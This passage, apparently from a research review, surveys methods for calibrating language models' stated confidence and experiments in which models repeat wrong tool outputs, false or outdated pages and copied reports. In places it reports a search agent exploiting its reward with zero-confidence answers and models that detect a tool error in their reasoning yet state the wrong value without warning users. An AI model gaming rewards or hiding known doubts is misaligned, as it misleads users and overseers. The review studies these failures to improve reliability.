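For a chance strictly between 0 and 1, this equals *a* only when the two weights are equal. For an answer with a 50% chance of being correct, the model does best by stating 67% if β₁ is twice β₂, and 33% if β₂ is twice β₁.

With equal weights of β, the reward can be written as (1 + β)*c* − β(*q* − *c*)², which is RLCR with a smaller confidence penalty, multiplied by a constant. Setting β to 0.5 gives the one-third version, apart from that constant. The margin-separated reward is therefore new only when its weights differ, and then it teaches the model to misstate its confidence. A designer who fears overconfident errors might accept that, just as they might accept a strict cap.

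The agent trained on the margin-separated reward still had an ECE of 0.303. Its accuracy was 45.5%, so if nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 76%, and a cap of 0.60 would probably still improve its Brier score. The study's baseline for post-hoc correction was also fairly weak. It used temperature scaling with the temperature fixed at 1.5, which lowered ECE only from 0.528 to 0.500. A temperature fitted to labelled answers would have been a stronger baseline.

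### From Wikipedia to live web search

Xuan and colleagues then connected the agents to a commercial web search service that none of them had used in training and asked them the SimpleQA-verified questions. The table compares the ordinary reward with the margin-separated one.

| Model | ECE, ordinary | ECE, margin-separated | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, margin-separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.659 | 0.823 |
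| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.204 | 0.176 | 0.831 | 0.790 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.140 | 0.034 | 0.825 | 0.765 |

ECE and the Brier score improved for all three models, and accuracy changed by at most one percentage point, but AUROC fell for two of them. Like a cap, a learned method can bring stated confidence closer to actual accuracy while making it worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

The same reward improved calibration in agents that wrote code for maths problems, though it changed their stated confidence much more than it improved their programs. On MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.151 to 0.057 with almost no change in accuracy. On AIME, it fell from about 0.69 to 0.57 for the 2024 problems and to 0.52 for the 2025 problems, so those agents were still badly overconfident.

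### Written rules as training material

Rules can also shape what a model learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, the study that mixed correct passages with misleading ones, wrote three rules for answering from retrieved text:

- If passages contradict each other, set them aside and answer from memory.
- Ignore irrelevant passages.
- If no passage helps, answer from memory.

In each case, the model's confidence should match the evidence it has left. After a conflict, for example, it should be about as confident as it would have been with no passages. The rules set no numerical limits, and they depend on what the passages contain, so they can lead to very different confidence in two retrieved claims.

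Liu and colleagues turned the rules into training examples as follows:

1. They combined HotpotQA questions with correct, contradictory, related and irrelevant passages.
2. The model wrote several responses to each question. Each response judged every passage and the group as a whole, then gave an answer and a confidence.
3. Software discarded responses that misjudged the passages or did not apply the relevant rule.
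4. From the remaining responses to each question, it kept the one with the lowest squared confidence error.
5. After balancing the kinds of passages, they fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples.

They compared the result with putting the rules in the prompt, and with training on the same answers and confidences without the reasoning. The figures below are averages across four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and four benchmarks.

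| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Training on answers and confidences only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Training on full responses that follow the rules | 0.296 | 0.73 |

The prompt alone produced about half of the ECE improvement but made the ranking slightly worse. Training without the reasoning produced almost no improvement on average. The models seem to have needed examples of how to derive a confidence from the passages, as well as the final number. Liu and colleagues report the full improvement as 10.9%, meaning 10.9 percentage points of ECE, or a relative reduction of about 27%.

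With passages from an actual Wikipedia search, the training also reduced average ECE from 0.49 to 0.30. Three of the four models became slightly more accurate, but Llama-3.1-8B, which had the largest improvement in calibration, lost about five percentage points of accuracy. In the earlier *Simpsons* example, where the untrained model had stated 80% confidence in a wrong planet, the trained model identified the conflict, applied the rule and stated 10%.

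The rule about conflicts is crude, however. If a national weather service gives the boiling point of water at a certain altitude as 90 °C and an anonymous forum post gives it as 80 °C, a sensible reader would trust the weather service rather than ignore both. Falling back on memory also works poorly for facts that change.

The fourth step may also teach the model some overconfidence. Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question, all with 90% confidence, and three are right. The software keeps one of the right ones because its squared error is only 0.01. The model then trains on an example with 90% confidence for a question it usually gets wrong. RLCR avoids this problem because all eight responses, including the five wrong ones, count towards the average reward.

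### Calibrators fitted afterwards

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer PopQA questions correctly from memory. It then fitted an isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with an estimate based on past accuracy and never gives a higher stated confidence a lower estimate. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.618 to 0.029.

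The improvement is large partly because the model was so badly calibrated before training. It got only 22.6% of the questions right from memory, so if nearly all the error was overconfidence, its stated confidence had averaged about 84%. Stating 23% for every question would also have brought ECE close to zero, so the low ECE after training doesn't show that the model could tell which facts it knew.

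The model was given the corrected confidence in its prompt and used it to decide whether to search. Searching multiplied the reward for a right answer by a discount that varied from question to question. If the discount is 0.5 and answers after a search are right 58% of the time, searching earns 0.29 on average, so the model should search only if its chance of answering correctly from memory is below 29%. The corrected confidence raised the model's average reward slightly, from 0.283 to 0.293. Always searching earned 0.213, and never searching earned 0.226.

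Ding and colleagues doubt that end-to-end reinforcement learning would teach this kind of correction, because they think a model trained for a long time on factual questions is more likely to memorise the facts than to learn how reliable its memory is. They did not test this on the factual questions. Their training experiments used a different task, in which an agent had to guess the format of a data file or accept a penalty to check it. After ordinary training, the agent always checked before its first attempt, whatever the penalty. An agent that also received estimated probabilities for each format adapted to the penalty and earned slightly more reward (0.268 against 0.259).

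That training rewarded success and low cost but never scored a stated confidence. RLCR does score it, and its ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA shows that training can teach a model to state much better calibrated confidence on familiar kinds of questions. The doubt is more persuasive for unfamiliar questions, where RLCR's ECE was 0.21. A developer with labelled answers from the new setting could refit a simple correction in minutes and apply it even to a model already trained for calibration.

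A calibrator can also use the content of the retrieved text, which a confidence cap for retrieved evidence does not use. *Sufficient Context* (Joren et al., 2025) combines the model's self-rated confidence with a judgement of whether the text is enough to answer the question.

*MIRAGE* (2026) takes a similar approach. It estimates how much noisy passages disturb the model, then uses a Bayesian calibrator to combine that estimate with the model's original uncertainty. The method needs no change to the search system, and the paper reports better calibration on general, financial, biomedical and film questions.

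Other methods ask the model to reconsider its answer. In *When to Trust*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) studied answers drawn from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links between things. They prompt the model for an answer, then prompt it twice more, telling it to assume it was wrong, first because the evidence was poor and then because it used the evidence badly. Each answer's score is its share of the three responses. They report better calibration on two sets of questions. However, the score can only be one third, two thirds or one, and a model that readily changes its answer when told it is wrong may abandon a correct one.

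Many assistants express confidence in words, so a corrected confidence score still has to be put into words. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a list of hedging phrases and used language models to estimate how confident each would sound. Their system corrects the confidence of a response, finds phrases that match the new level and has a language model rewrite the response with them. This reduced calibration error by up to 58% on familiar kinds of questions. Since the estimates came from language models, human readers may interpret the phrases differently.

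### Letting the user set the standard

A user may care less about the exact confidence than about whether an answer meets some standard. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow a target in the prompt, such as "answer only if you are at least 80% likely to be right". With a target of *p*, a right answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *p*/(1 − *p*). At a target of 0.8, a wrong answer therefore loses 4. The average reward for answering is

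(*a* − *p*) / (1 − *p*),

which is positive exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

Earlier researchers had tried this reward and found that their model ignored the target. He and colleagues trace the failure to a standard step in the training algorithm, which takes the rewards for several responses to the same question, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. For example, if half the responses are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 at a target of 0.5, and 1 and −9 at a target of 0.9. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after this step, so the larger penalty has no effect.

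The solution was to leave out the division. This made training unstable at high targets, so He and colleagues gradually shrank the rewards during training. At a target of 0.9, the loss for a wrong answer fell from 9 to 0.9, and the reward for a right one fell in proportion.

The final form of this reward is closely related to RLCR. At target *p*, it gives 1 − *p* for a right answer and −*p* for a wrong one. Suppose a model states confidence *q* and answers whenever the target is no higher than *q*. Its average reward over all targets from 0 to 1 is *q* − *q*²/2 if it is right and −*q*²/2 if it is wrong, which is exactly half the RLCR reward. Stating 80% is therefore equivalent to answering at every target up to 80%.

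He et al. trained models of 4 and 30 billion parameters and tested them on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the smaller model declined rose from 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on those it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

They also measured the average shortfall, which is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 0.9. Across all questions pooled together, the shortfall was 0.001 for the larger model and 0.025 for an RLCR model of the same size. The gap was wider between the smaller models (0.013 against 0.090), but much of it may come from the scoring. The smaller RLCR model's shortfall was exactly 0.090 on several benchmarks, including easy school maths, where it got 93% right. A model would get this figure if it met every target up to 0.8, answered nothing at 0.9 because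 it never stated 90% confidence or more, and had its accuracy there counted as zero. On a score that gives credit for useful answers, RLCR did better at the smaller size (0.235 against 0.214) and worse at the larger one (0.236 against 0.261).

Obscure facts were a serious weakness for both methods. On SimpleQA-verified without a search tool, the larger model trained on targets got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. Its average shortfall was 0.368, close to the 0.375 it would have had if its accuracy had stayed at 8.3% whatever the target. Training on targets reduced the number of errors by making the model decline more often, but the answers it still gave were hardly more reliable. A hospital that asked this model for 90% accuracy on such questions would not get it. Blocking all answers from memory would work better, and ordinary software could do that if it could identify which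 answers came from memory.

### Larger models, longer answers and unfamiliar sources

The largest model in these training experiments had 30 billion parameters, and most had between 3 and 8 billion. Nearly all of them were badly overconfident before training. Some of the strongest current models, however, are underconfident on certain tasks. A truthful reward should in principle raise their stated confidence, which a cap can't do. Someone needs to test this, because larger models may also be better at finding strategies such as the zero-confidence answers of Xuan and colleagues' search agent.

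The main training experiments used questions with short answers that software or another model could mark as right or wrong. A long report might contain forty claims, some from a search, some from memory and some inferred from both. Readers can learn little about any of these claims from a single confidence number for the whole report, as Liu and colleagues point out. Rewarding each claim separately would require a reliable way to check each one and to decide how to divide the report into claims. The model might also learn to fill its reports with easy claims, since these would get the highest rewards.

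Calibration training has carried over between some sources. A model trained with RLCR on supplied paragraphs was much less well calibrated when it answered from memory. Xuan and colleagues' agents, trained with Wikipedia, had better ECE when they used web search, but their ranking results were mixed. None of these experiments trained a model on search and then tested it with an unfamiliar database, a calculator or notes from earlier conversations. They also didn't give the model or calibrator a label for the source class, so they can't show how much a label would add to the information already in the input. A direct test would train the same model with and without source labels, leave one source out of training, and compare the two versions' stated confidence on the omitted source.

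## Experiments in which a tool or a retrieved page is wrong

An assistant can correctly name the source of a claim and still be wrong, because the source itself is wrong. Sources fail in several ways, and each leaves different clues. The table assumes that the model is almost certain of every claim, and caps its confidence at the made-up limits from the first section, 0.95 for a tool read and 0.85 for retrieval.

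| What went wrong | Example | Confidence after the cap | What a learned signal would need to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returned a wrong value without an error | The boiling-point program prints 80 °C for 3,000 metres | 0.95 | The value is implausible, or a separate estimate disagrees |
| The page is false | A forum post gives 80 °C | 0.85 | Other pages or the model's memory disagree, or the site has a poor record |
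| The page is out of date | A page names a warden who has since left the mountain hut | 0.85 | The page is old, and such facts change |
| The model misread a correct page | It takes the figure from the column for feet | 0.85 | The line it relied on does not support the claim |
| The tool answered a different question | A directory ignores "open in winter" and counts every hut | 0.95 | The count stays the same when the condition changes |

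The cap would give a correct claim from the same source the same confidence, so it limits the harm from each error but doesn't help the cook find the error. A learned signal could help, but only if the clue reaches the model and changes its confidence.

### Wrong values without an error message

In an early experiment, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models 300 arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result corrupted by changing a digit, the magnitude or the sign. The models often copied the wrong result, and their accuracy was up to 47% lower than without a calculator. With a plain prompt, GPT-3.5 got 23% of the problems right and GPT-4 got 76%. Models were better at rejecting a wrong result than at replacing it with the right one. They rejected results more often when more of the digits had changed, but the numerical size of the error mattered much less.

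Later models still repeat wrong values from tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a second model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code, replacing the relevant part of each result with a plausible error. The last column below covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

| Tool | Model used the wrong content | The same, on questions it could answer alone |
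|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models repeated even some absurd errors, including 12.6% of search results with substitutions such as "11" for the German chancellor and 24.5% of code results that were wrong by a factor of 2 to 101.

Models varied widely around these averages. Muse-Glimmer-30B repeated 4.9% of the plausible code errors and GPT-5.4-nano repeated 60.4%, so the same tool would need very different confidence caps for the two. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, still used plausible false search results about half the time.

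How a result reaches the model may also matter. Six models used 40.2% of wrong code results that came from a tool, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user supplied them. The two set-ups also differed in which tools the model could use, so the label "tool" may not explain the whole gap. A table of confidence caps that gives tool results the highest cap would do little to correct this reliance on wrong tool results.

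Models detect tool faults far more often when the tool returns an error message than when it returns a plausible wrong value. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, put faults into the tools of six models working through tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. Versions trained to reason at length had a detection rate 9.3 percentage points lower than their ordinary counterparts.

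Detection was lower still in online-shopping tasks. *RITE* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and counted an error as noticed only if the model both identified it and tried to fix it. The models noticed 21–34% of silent errors, and their success rates fell from 72–83% to 28–40%. They were worst at noticing wrong categories. In one example, a tool labels a fan of local football as interested in blockchain because one of the videos mentions fan tokens. The model can detect this error only by comparing the label with what the user watches.

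In these tasks, calling the tool again would have returned the correct value, but models that noticed an error often didn't retry. Some that retried then misused the evidence. One agent merged two recovered topics when it had to choose between them.

Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently giving an invented answer, typically because it accepted the faulty data when it first saw it. In *When Tools Lie* (2026), corrupted results lowered Haiku's accuracy on maths problems from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%, though each figure is based on only about 30 trials.

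Models can also trust tools too little. According to *When to Trust Tools?* (2026), the model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result in 40% to 60% of wrong answers on maths tasks, and the model followed its own reasoning in over half of the conflicts. If a model used its confidence numbers to choose between its own answer and the tool's, lowering the numbers for every tool result would make it more likely to keep its own answer when the tool is right.

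### Doubt that never reaches the user

A model may detect an error and still state the wrong value. Yang and colleagues examined the written reasoning of two Qwen models in runs where the models repeated a wrong code result. In that reasoning, the models mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of the runs and the correct value in 64% to 73%. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that used wrong content included a warning to the user.

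Linear probes on the internal activations of three models gave an even clearer signal, separating correct from corrupted code results with an AUROC of at least 0.993. A calibrator could use the output of such a probe, but the probe would first have to work on kinds of corruption absent from its training. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, also found that both token probabilities and stated confidence lose information that the activations contain. They studied multiple-choice questions without tools, so their result supports using activations to estimate confidence in general more than using them to detect faulty tool results.

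### The right answer to a different question

Tools can also return a result that is accurate for a different request. *SHIELDA* (2025) cites a tool that returned publications from 2024 when the request was for 2020. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases, and 11 silently ignored part of a request or cut the results short. Some counts were up to 691 times too large.

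They then asked seven open models how many records in a catalogue met two or three conditions, while the catalogue mishandled the request without reporting an error. Software outside the model checked each count with extra queries. Suppose the catalogue holds 120 blood samples, and the question is how many came from women. The number from women plus the number not from women should equal 120. If the catalogue ignores the condition on sex, it returns 120 for both queries, and the sum of 240 shows that something is wrong. The table shows the results of different responses to a failed check.

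| Response to a failed check | Wrong answers with faults | Right answers without faults |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 84.9% |
| Warn the model | 70.1% | 86.3% |
| Warn it and allow "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 83.5% |
| Withhold the count | 1.7% | 84.9% |

The warning is a simple verdict on the source of the evidence, and it barely reduced the number of wrong answers. But the models' stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 when nothing was wrong. A reader is much less likely to rely on a wrong count stated with 0.43 confidence than on one stated with 1.00, so the error rate alone understates the warning's benefit. A cap of 0.95 would have lowered stated confidence far less.

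The warning worked because the extra queries had produced evidence of a fault. When another model judged the results without that evidence, 71.7% of answers were still wrong. Sending every request twice left 74.4% of answers wrong, because the catalogue returned the same wrong result both times.

The same warning had very different effects on three newer models. It cut wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 62.3% to 53.9% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse with it. When the count was withheld, all three answered wrongly at most 1.4% of the time.

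Withholding usually leaves the user with no answer, and under faults the open models' correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. The check also misses faults that keep the sums consistent. On six new kinds of fault, the software alone reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

### Warnings and stated reliability

Prompting a model to doubt its tools has had mixed results. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a one-sentence warning that the calculator could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 23% to 53% and GPT-4's from 76% to 82%. Adding a confidence score for each result usually made little further difference. The score was unrealistic, because Sun and colleagues calculated it by comparing the wrong result with the right one.

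When Kraishan told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result in the middle of longer tasks, they did not get measurably better at detecting errors. Zhang and colleagues added a separate step in which the model considered whether to trust each result. With this step, three models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but completed only slightly more tasks.

Yang and colleagues found that asking models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced their use of wrong code results from 40.2% to 30.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy on correct ones. For search, the same request reduced their use of false results only from 75.4% to 70.0%. Asking models to compare search results with their own knowledge reduced it slightly more, to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on correct results from 94.2% to 90.9%.

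Stating a source's reliability had far less effect than it should have. Six models used false search results 71.5% of the time when a label gave the results' reliability as 0.10, and 73.7% of the time when it gave 0.95.

Bayes' rule determines how much a model's confidence should change with the reliability of a source. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, told small models that a source suggested one of four answers and was right with probability *r*. If the source's errors are spread evenly over the other answers, the log-odds of the suggested answer should change by ln(3*r*/(1 − *r*)). This is zero at *r* = 25%, where the source is no better than a random guess, and negative below that. Raising *r* from 5% to 95% should therefore add 5.89 to the log-odds. It added 1.46 for Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 for Gemma 4 E2B, and both models gave the suggested answer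 more probability even when told that the source was always wrong.

Larger models can err in another way. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (2026) gave models a task description with a stated chance of being relevant, followed by examples that could show whether it was. When the stated chance was 50%, GPT-6 Sol gave the description a nearly fixed weight and did not adjust it properly for the examples. A table of reliabilities in the prompt could therefore influence one model too little and another too rigidly. Software that caps the final number avoids the first problem, but its limit is just as rigid.

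Training has not solved the problem either. Yang and colleagues tried several common training methods on search agents. At best, these reduced the use of false results by 4.7 percentage points in one of the three main models, and accuracy on correct results fell by 1.7 points. RLCR rewards accurate stated confidence, but none of these methods do, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether calibration training would help.

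### False pages and correct memories

*ClashEval*, by Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), measured how often models followed a wrong passage when their own answer was right. Yang and colleagues say the study related this rate to the size of the error and the model's prior confidence. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), it found that models followed the passage more often when their own belief was weak. This is sensible, and a confidence cap for retrieved evidence would ignore how strong that belief was.

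The wording of a false passage also matters. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two experiments. In the older one, researchers only swapped a name in an existing passage, and models kept their own answer 47% of the time. In the other, researchers used fluent text written to support the wrong answer, and models followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. It also cites a test in which highly plausible conflicts reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. Fluent text is easy to produce, so a calibrator should give fluency little weight.

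A model has more reason to rely on search results for facts that change over time, because its memory may be out of date, but studies disagree about whether models do so. In Yang and colleagues' tests, models used false search results more often for facts that change quickly than for facts that never change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports the opposite, that context was least likely to persuade a model about changeable facts. The two studies measured persuasion differently, which may explain the disagreement. Models gave up correct answers even for permanent facts. All 14 of Yang and colleagues' models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II when given false search results.

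An outdated page is harder to detect because its text can be entirely plausible. Zhang and colleagues left outdated values out of their tests because an agent can't recognise one without earlier or dated evidence. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) reports that when models receive both an old note and a newer one, more capable models rely less on the old one. Passing the date of every page to the model or the calibrator is therefore a practical first step.

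A model should resist false corrections but accept true ones. *Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) measured both abilities by having a simulated user suggest a right or wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. The table gives results for six of the ten models.

| Model | Gave up a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Accepted a right suggestion after a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
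| GPT-4o | 8.3% | 79.9% | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7% | 59.0% | 54.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6% | 99.8% | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.9% | 31.6% | 27.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9% | 35.8% | −14.1 |

GPT-4o mini held firmly to its right answers, but it also rejected most true corrections. SmolLM3 accepted whatever the user suggested, so its agreement did not indicate whether the suggestion was right. These models are old by current standards, and a user's suggestion differs from a retrieved page. It would still be useful to measure both how often models keep right answers and how often they accept true corrections from pages and tools, since most of the experiments above focus on whether models resist false content.

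### A conversion tool against a rough estimate

*Don't Pick a Winner* proposes combining an explicit level of trust in the source with a learned confidence in each fact the model remembers. An example shows why both numbers matter. A cook asks how many litres are in five US gallons. The model estimates 19 and is 90% sure that the true figure is within a litre of that. A conversion tool that is right 99% of the time returns 22.7.

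Assume that the tool and the estimate err independently, that both percentages are accurate for questions like this, and that a wrong result from the tool always contradicts the estimate. A conflict can then arise in three ways:

- The tool is right and the estimate is wrong: 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.099.
- The tool is wrong and the estimate is right: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009.
- Both are wrong: 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001.

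The total is 0.109, so the tool is right in 0.099 / 0.109, or about 91%, of conflicts. A conflict should therefore lower confidence in the tool from 99% to 91%. This is the same as multiplying the odds of 99 to 1 in the tool's favour by 0.10, the chance that the estimate is wrong.

How far confidence in the tool should fall depends heavily on how reliable the model's own estimate is. If such estimates are right 99% of the time, confidence in the tool should fall to about 50%. If the model is overconfident and they are right only 60% of the time, it should fall only to about 98%. A learned signal therefore needs a calibrated estimate as well as the ability to spot the conflict.

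The model could also use the returned value as evidence. Five imperial gallons are 22.7 litres, so the tool has probably used the wrong gallon. A model that recognised this should lower its confidence far below 91%. Running the tool again would not help, because it would return the same value.

A fixed limit of 0.95 for tool reads is the same whether the tool and the estimate agree or conflict. Under the same assumptions, they agree 89.1% of the time, and the tool is always right when they do. The cap makes confidence too low in those cases and leaves it too high when they conflict. The average squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0024 with the cap, about three times the 0.0008 that results from stating 0.99 every time.

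### When the model misses the conflict

A defender of caps can reply that this calculation is useless if the model never makes it. This is a strong reply because models often miss silent errors, or notice them without telling the user. A cap enforced by ordinary software works even if the model skips the calculation. In the gallon example, it would lower the stated confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 in the conflicting cases, removing about half of the excess.

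Whether the cap helps overall depends on how often the tool fails. Lowering confidence from 0.99 to 0.95 improves the Brier score only if fewer than 97% of the claims are right, because 0.97 is the midpoint between the two values. For a tool that is right 90% of the time, the cap would reduce the squared gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.0081 to 0.0025.

However, the experiments with planted errors can't supply the limits on confidence, because the researchers chose how often the source was wrong. A developer has to measure how often each source is wrong in actual use. Suppose that 5% of search results contain a false answer and 1% of code results are wrong. If the model repeated false content at the average rates in Yang and colleagues' tests, it would do so in 3.4% of searches and 0.4% of code runs. If 10% of code results were wrong, it would do so in 3.6% of code runs, and search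 would no longer need the lower limit.

When a claim can be reliably checked, a rule based on that check is much better than one based on the class of source. Dip and colleagues' software withheld only the counts that failed the sum test, so it did not make the assistant less confident in catalogue searches that had worked. Many claims have no such check, and for those a modest cap may be the only protection against an error that the model doesn't notice.

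## Experiments with repeated claims and stored notes

Agreement between two sources is weaker evidence when one copied the other. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and each report of it is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Two independent reports raise them to 16 to 1, or 94%. If the second report copies the first, the probability should stay at 80%. A model that treated five copies of the same report as independent would reach odds of 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%.

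Capping confidence in retrieved claims at 85% corrects part of this error. An assistant that retrieves five copies of one report then states 85%, close to the correct 80%. But it also states 85% for five independent reports, which justify 99.9%. If it would state 99.9% in both cases without the cap, the cap improves its Brier score only if more than about 37% of these groups of five are copies.

### Copies taken for confirmation

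*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether language models make this mistake. The researchers showed four models 80 false claims about invented people, supported by news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. The models had no way of knowing which claims were true, and they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates. The table gives the share of false claims that each model accepted.

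| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

Llama and phi4 treated reprints as strong confirmation and gave the note little or no weight. The variety of outlets explains part of this. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. The smaller increases for the two Gemini models could be due to chance.

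Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies of a report provide no more evidence than one, but the model accepted 64% of the claims after one report and none after three copies with the note. It also rejected every true claim about invented people that came with the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim instead of using it to count the sources.

Rewordings of a single document can persuade a model more than separate documents do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) gave models documents that contradicted their own answers. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer in 67.6% of cases when the documents were distinct, and in 76.5% when they were rewordings of a single document. Distinct documents changed more answers when there were only one or two, but rewordings changed more as the number grew. A confidence score that counts supporting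 passages, like the one Knafou and colleagues built for film questions, can also mistake rewordings for additional evidence.

### One weak origin behind several pages

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tests whether assistants notice when several web pages repeating a claim all depend on one weak source. It contains 100 invented claims, each repeated in this way. For 96 of them, there is also a control in which independent primary records support the same claim.

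One question is about the melting point of Karneth bronze, an alloy that doesn't exist. Four pages, including a metals encyclopedia and a trade news site, give 924 °C as firmly established. All four cite the same blog, whose author melts scrap in a garage, never got a clean thermometer reading and offers the number as a hunch. GPT-4o-mini replied that the figure was "widely documented across multiple sources". In the control, a laboratory report and an alloy registry entry independently support the figure.

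A judge model labelled each answer by whether it presented the claim as established. Five people labelled some of the same answers, and their majority label on this point matched the model's in all 72 cases that Jiao and colleagues compared.

The last two columns of the table come from a stricter test. All the pages had the same neutral style, and only two citation links differed, so that the claim rested either on one origin or on two independent ones. Each figure is the share of claims the model presented as established.

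| Model | Weak origin | Control | Links only: one origin | Links only: two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
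| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Seven models presented between 29% and 96% of the weak claims as established. The other five did so for at most 5%. These five also accepted most of the controls, so they weren't cautious about everything.

Haiku and Sonnet look much less discerning in the links-only test, presenting more than half of the single-origin claims as established. In the main test they had probably reacted to the wording of the original source, such as the blogger's admission of guessing. When nothing but the links changed, the only models that changed their answers decisively were GPT-5.5, o3, Opus and, in a separate test by Jiao and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro (18% against 99%).

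Expressions of doubt affected every model. When the original pages called their figure a personal guess, no model presented more than 4% of the claims as established, whether the claim had one origin or two.

The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios. The five OpenAI and Google models in the weaker group averaged 67% on the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, but 31% and 39% on smaller sets written by o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each of the ten commercial models still stayed in the same group on all three sets. The test also measures wording, not calibration. An invented claim is neither right nor wrong, so nobody can calculate how often "well established" was justified.

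### From a citation graph to a verdict

Jiao and colleagues then gave GPT-4o-mini extra information about the sources for 30 of the weak claims, to find out what the model was missing.

| Added to the pages | Weak claims presented as established |
|---|---|
| The full citation graph | 22 of 30 |
| The origin to which the pages lead back | 6 of 30 |
| The model's own written diagnosis of the sources | 4 of 30 |
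| A provenance verdict | 0 of 30 |

The model could have inferred from the graph that the pages shared an origin, but it rarely did so when writing its answer. The verdict included this conclusion explicitly.

A model can also judge evidence correctly but fail to carry that judgment into its later answers. When GPT-4o was asked to classify the sources, it correctly marked 97 of the 100 weak claims as weak or circular. When it had to answer from its own short summary, without the pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its classification to the summary reduced that number to 3.

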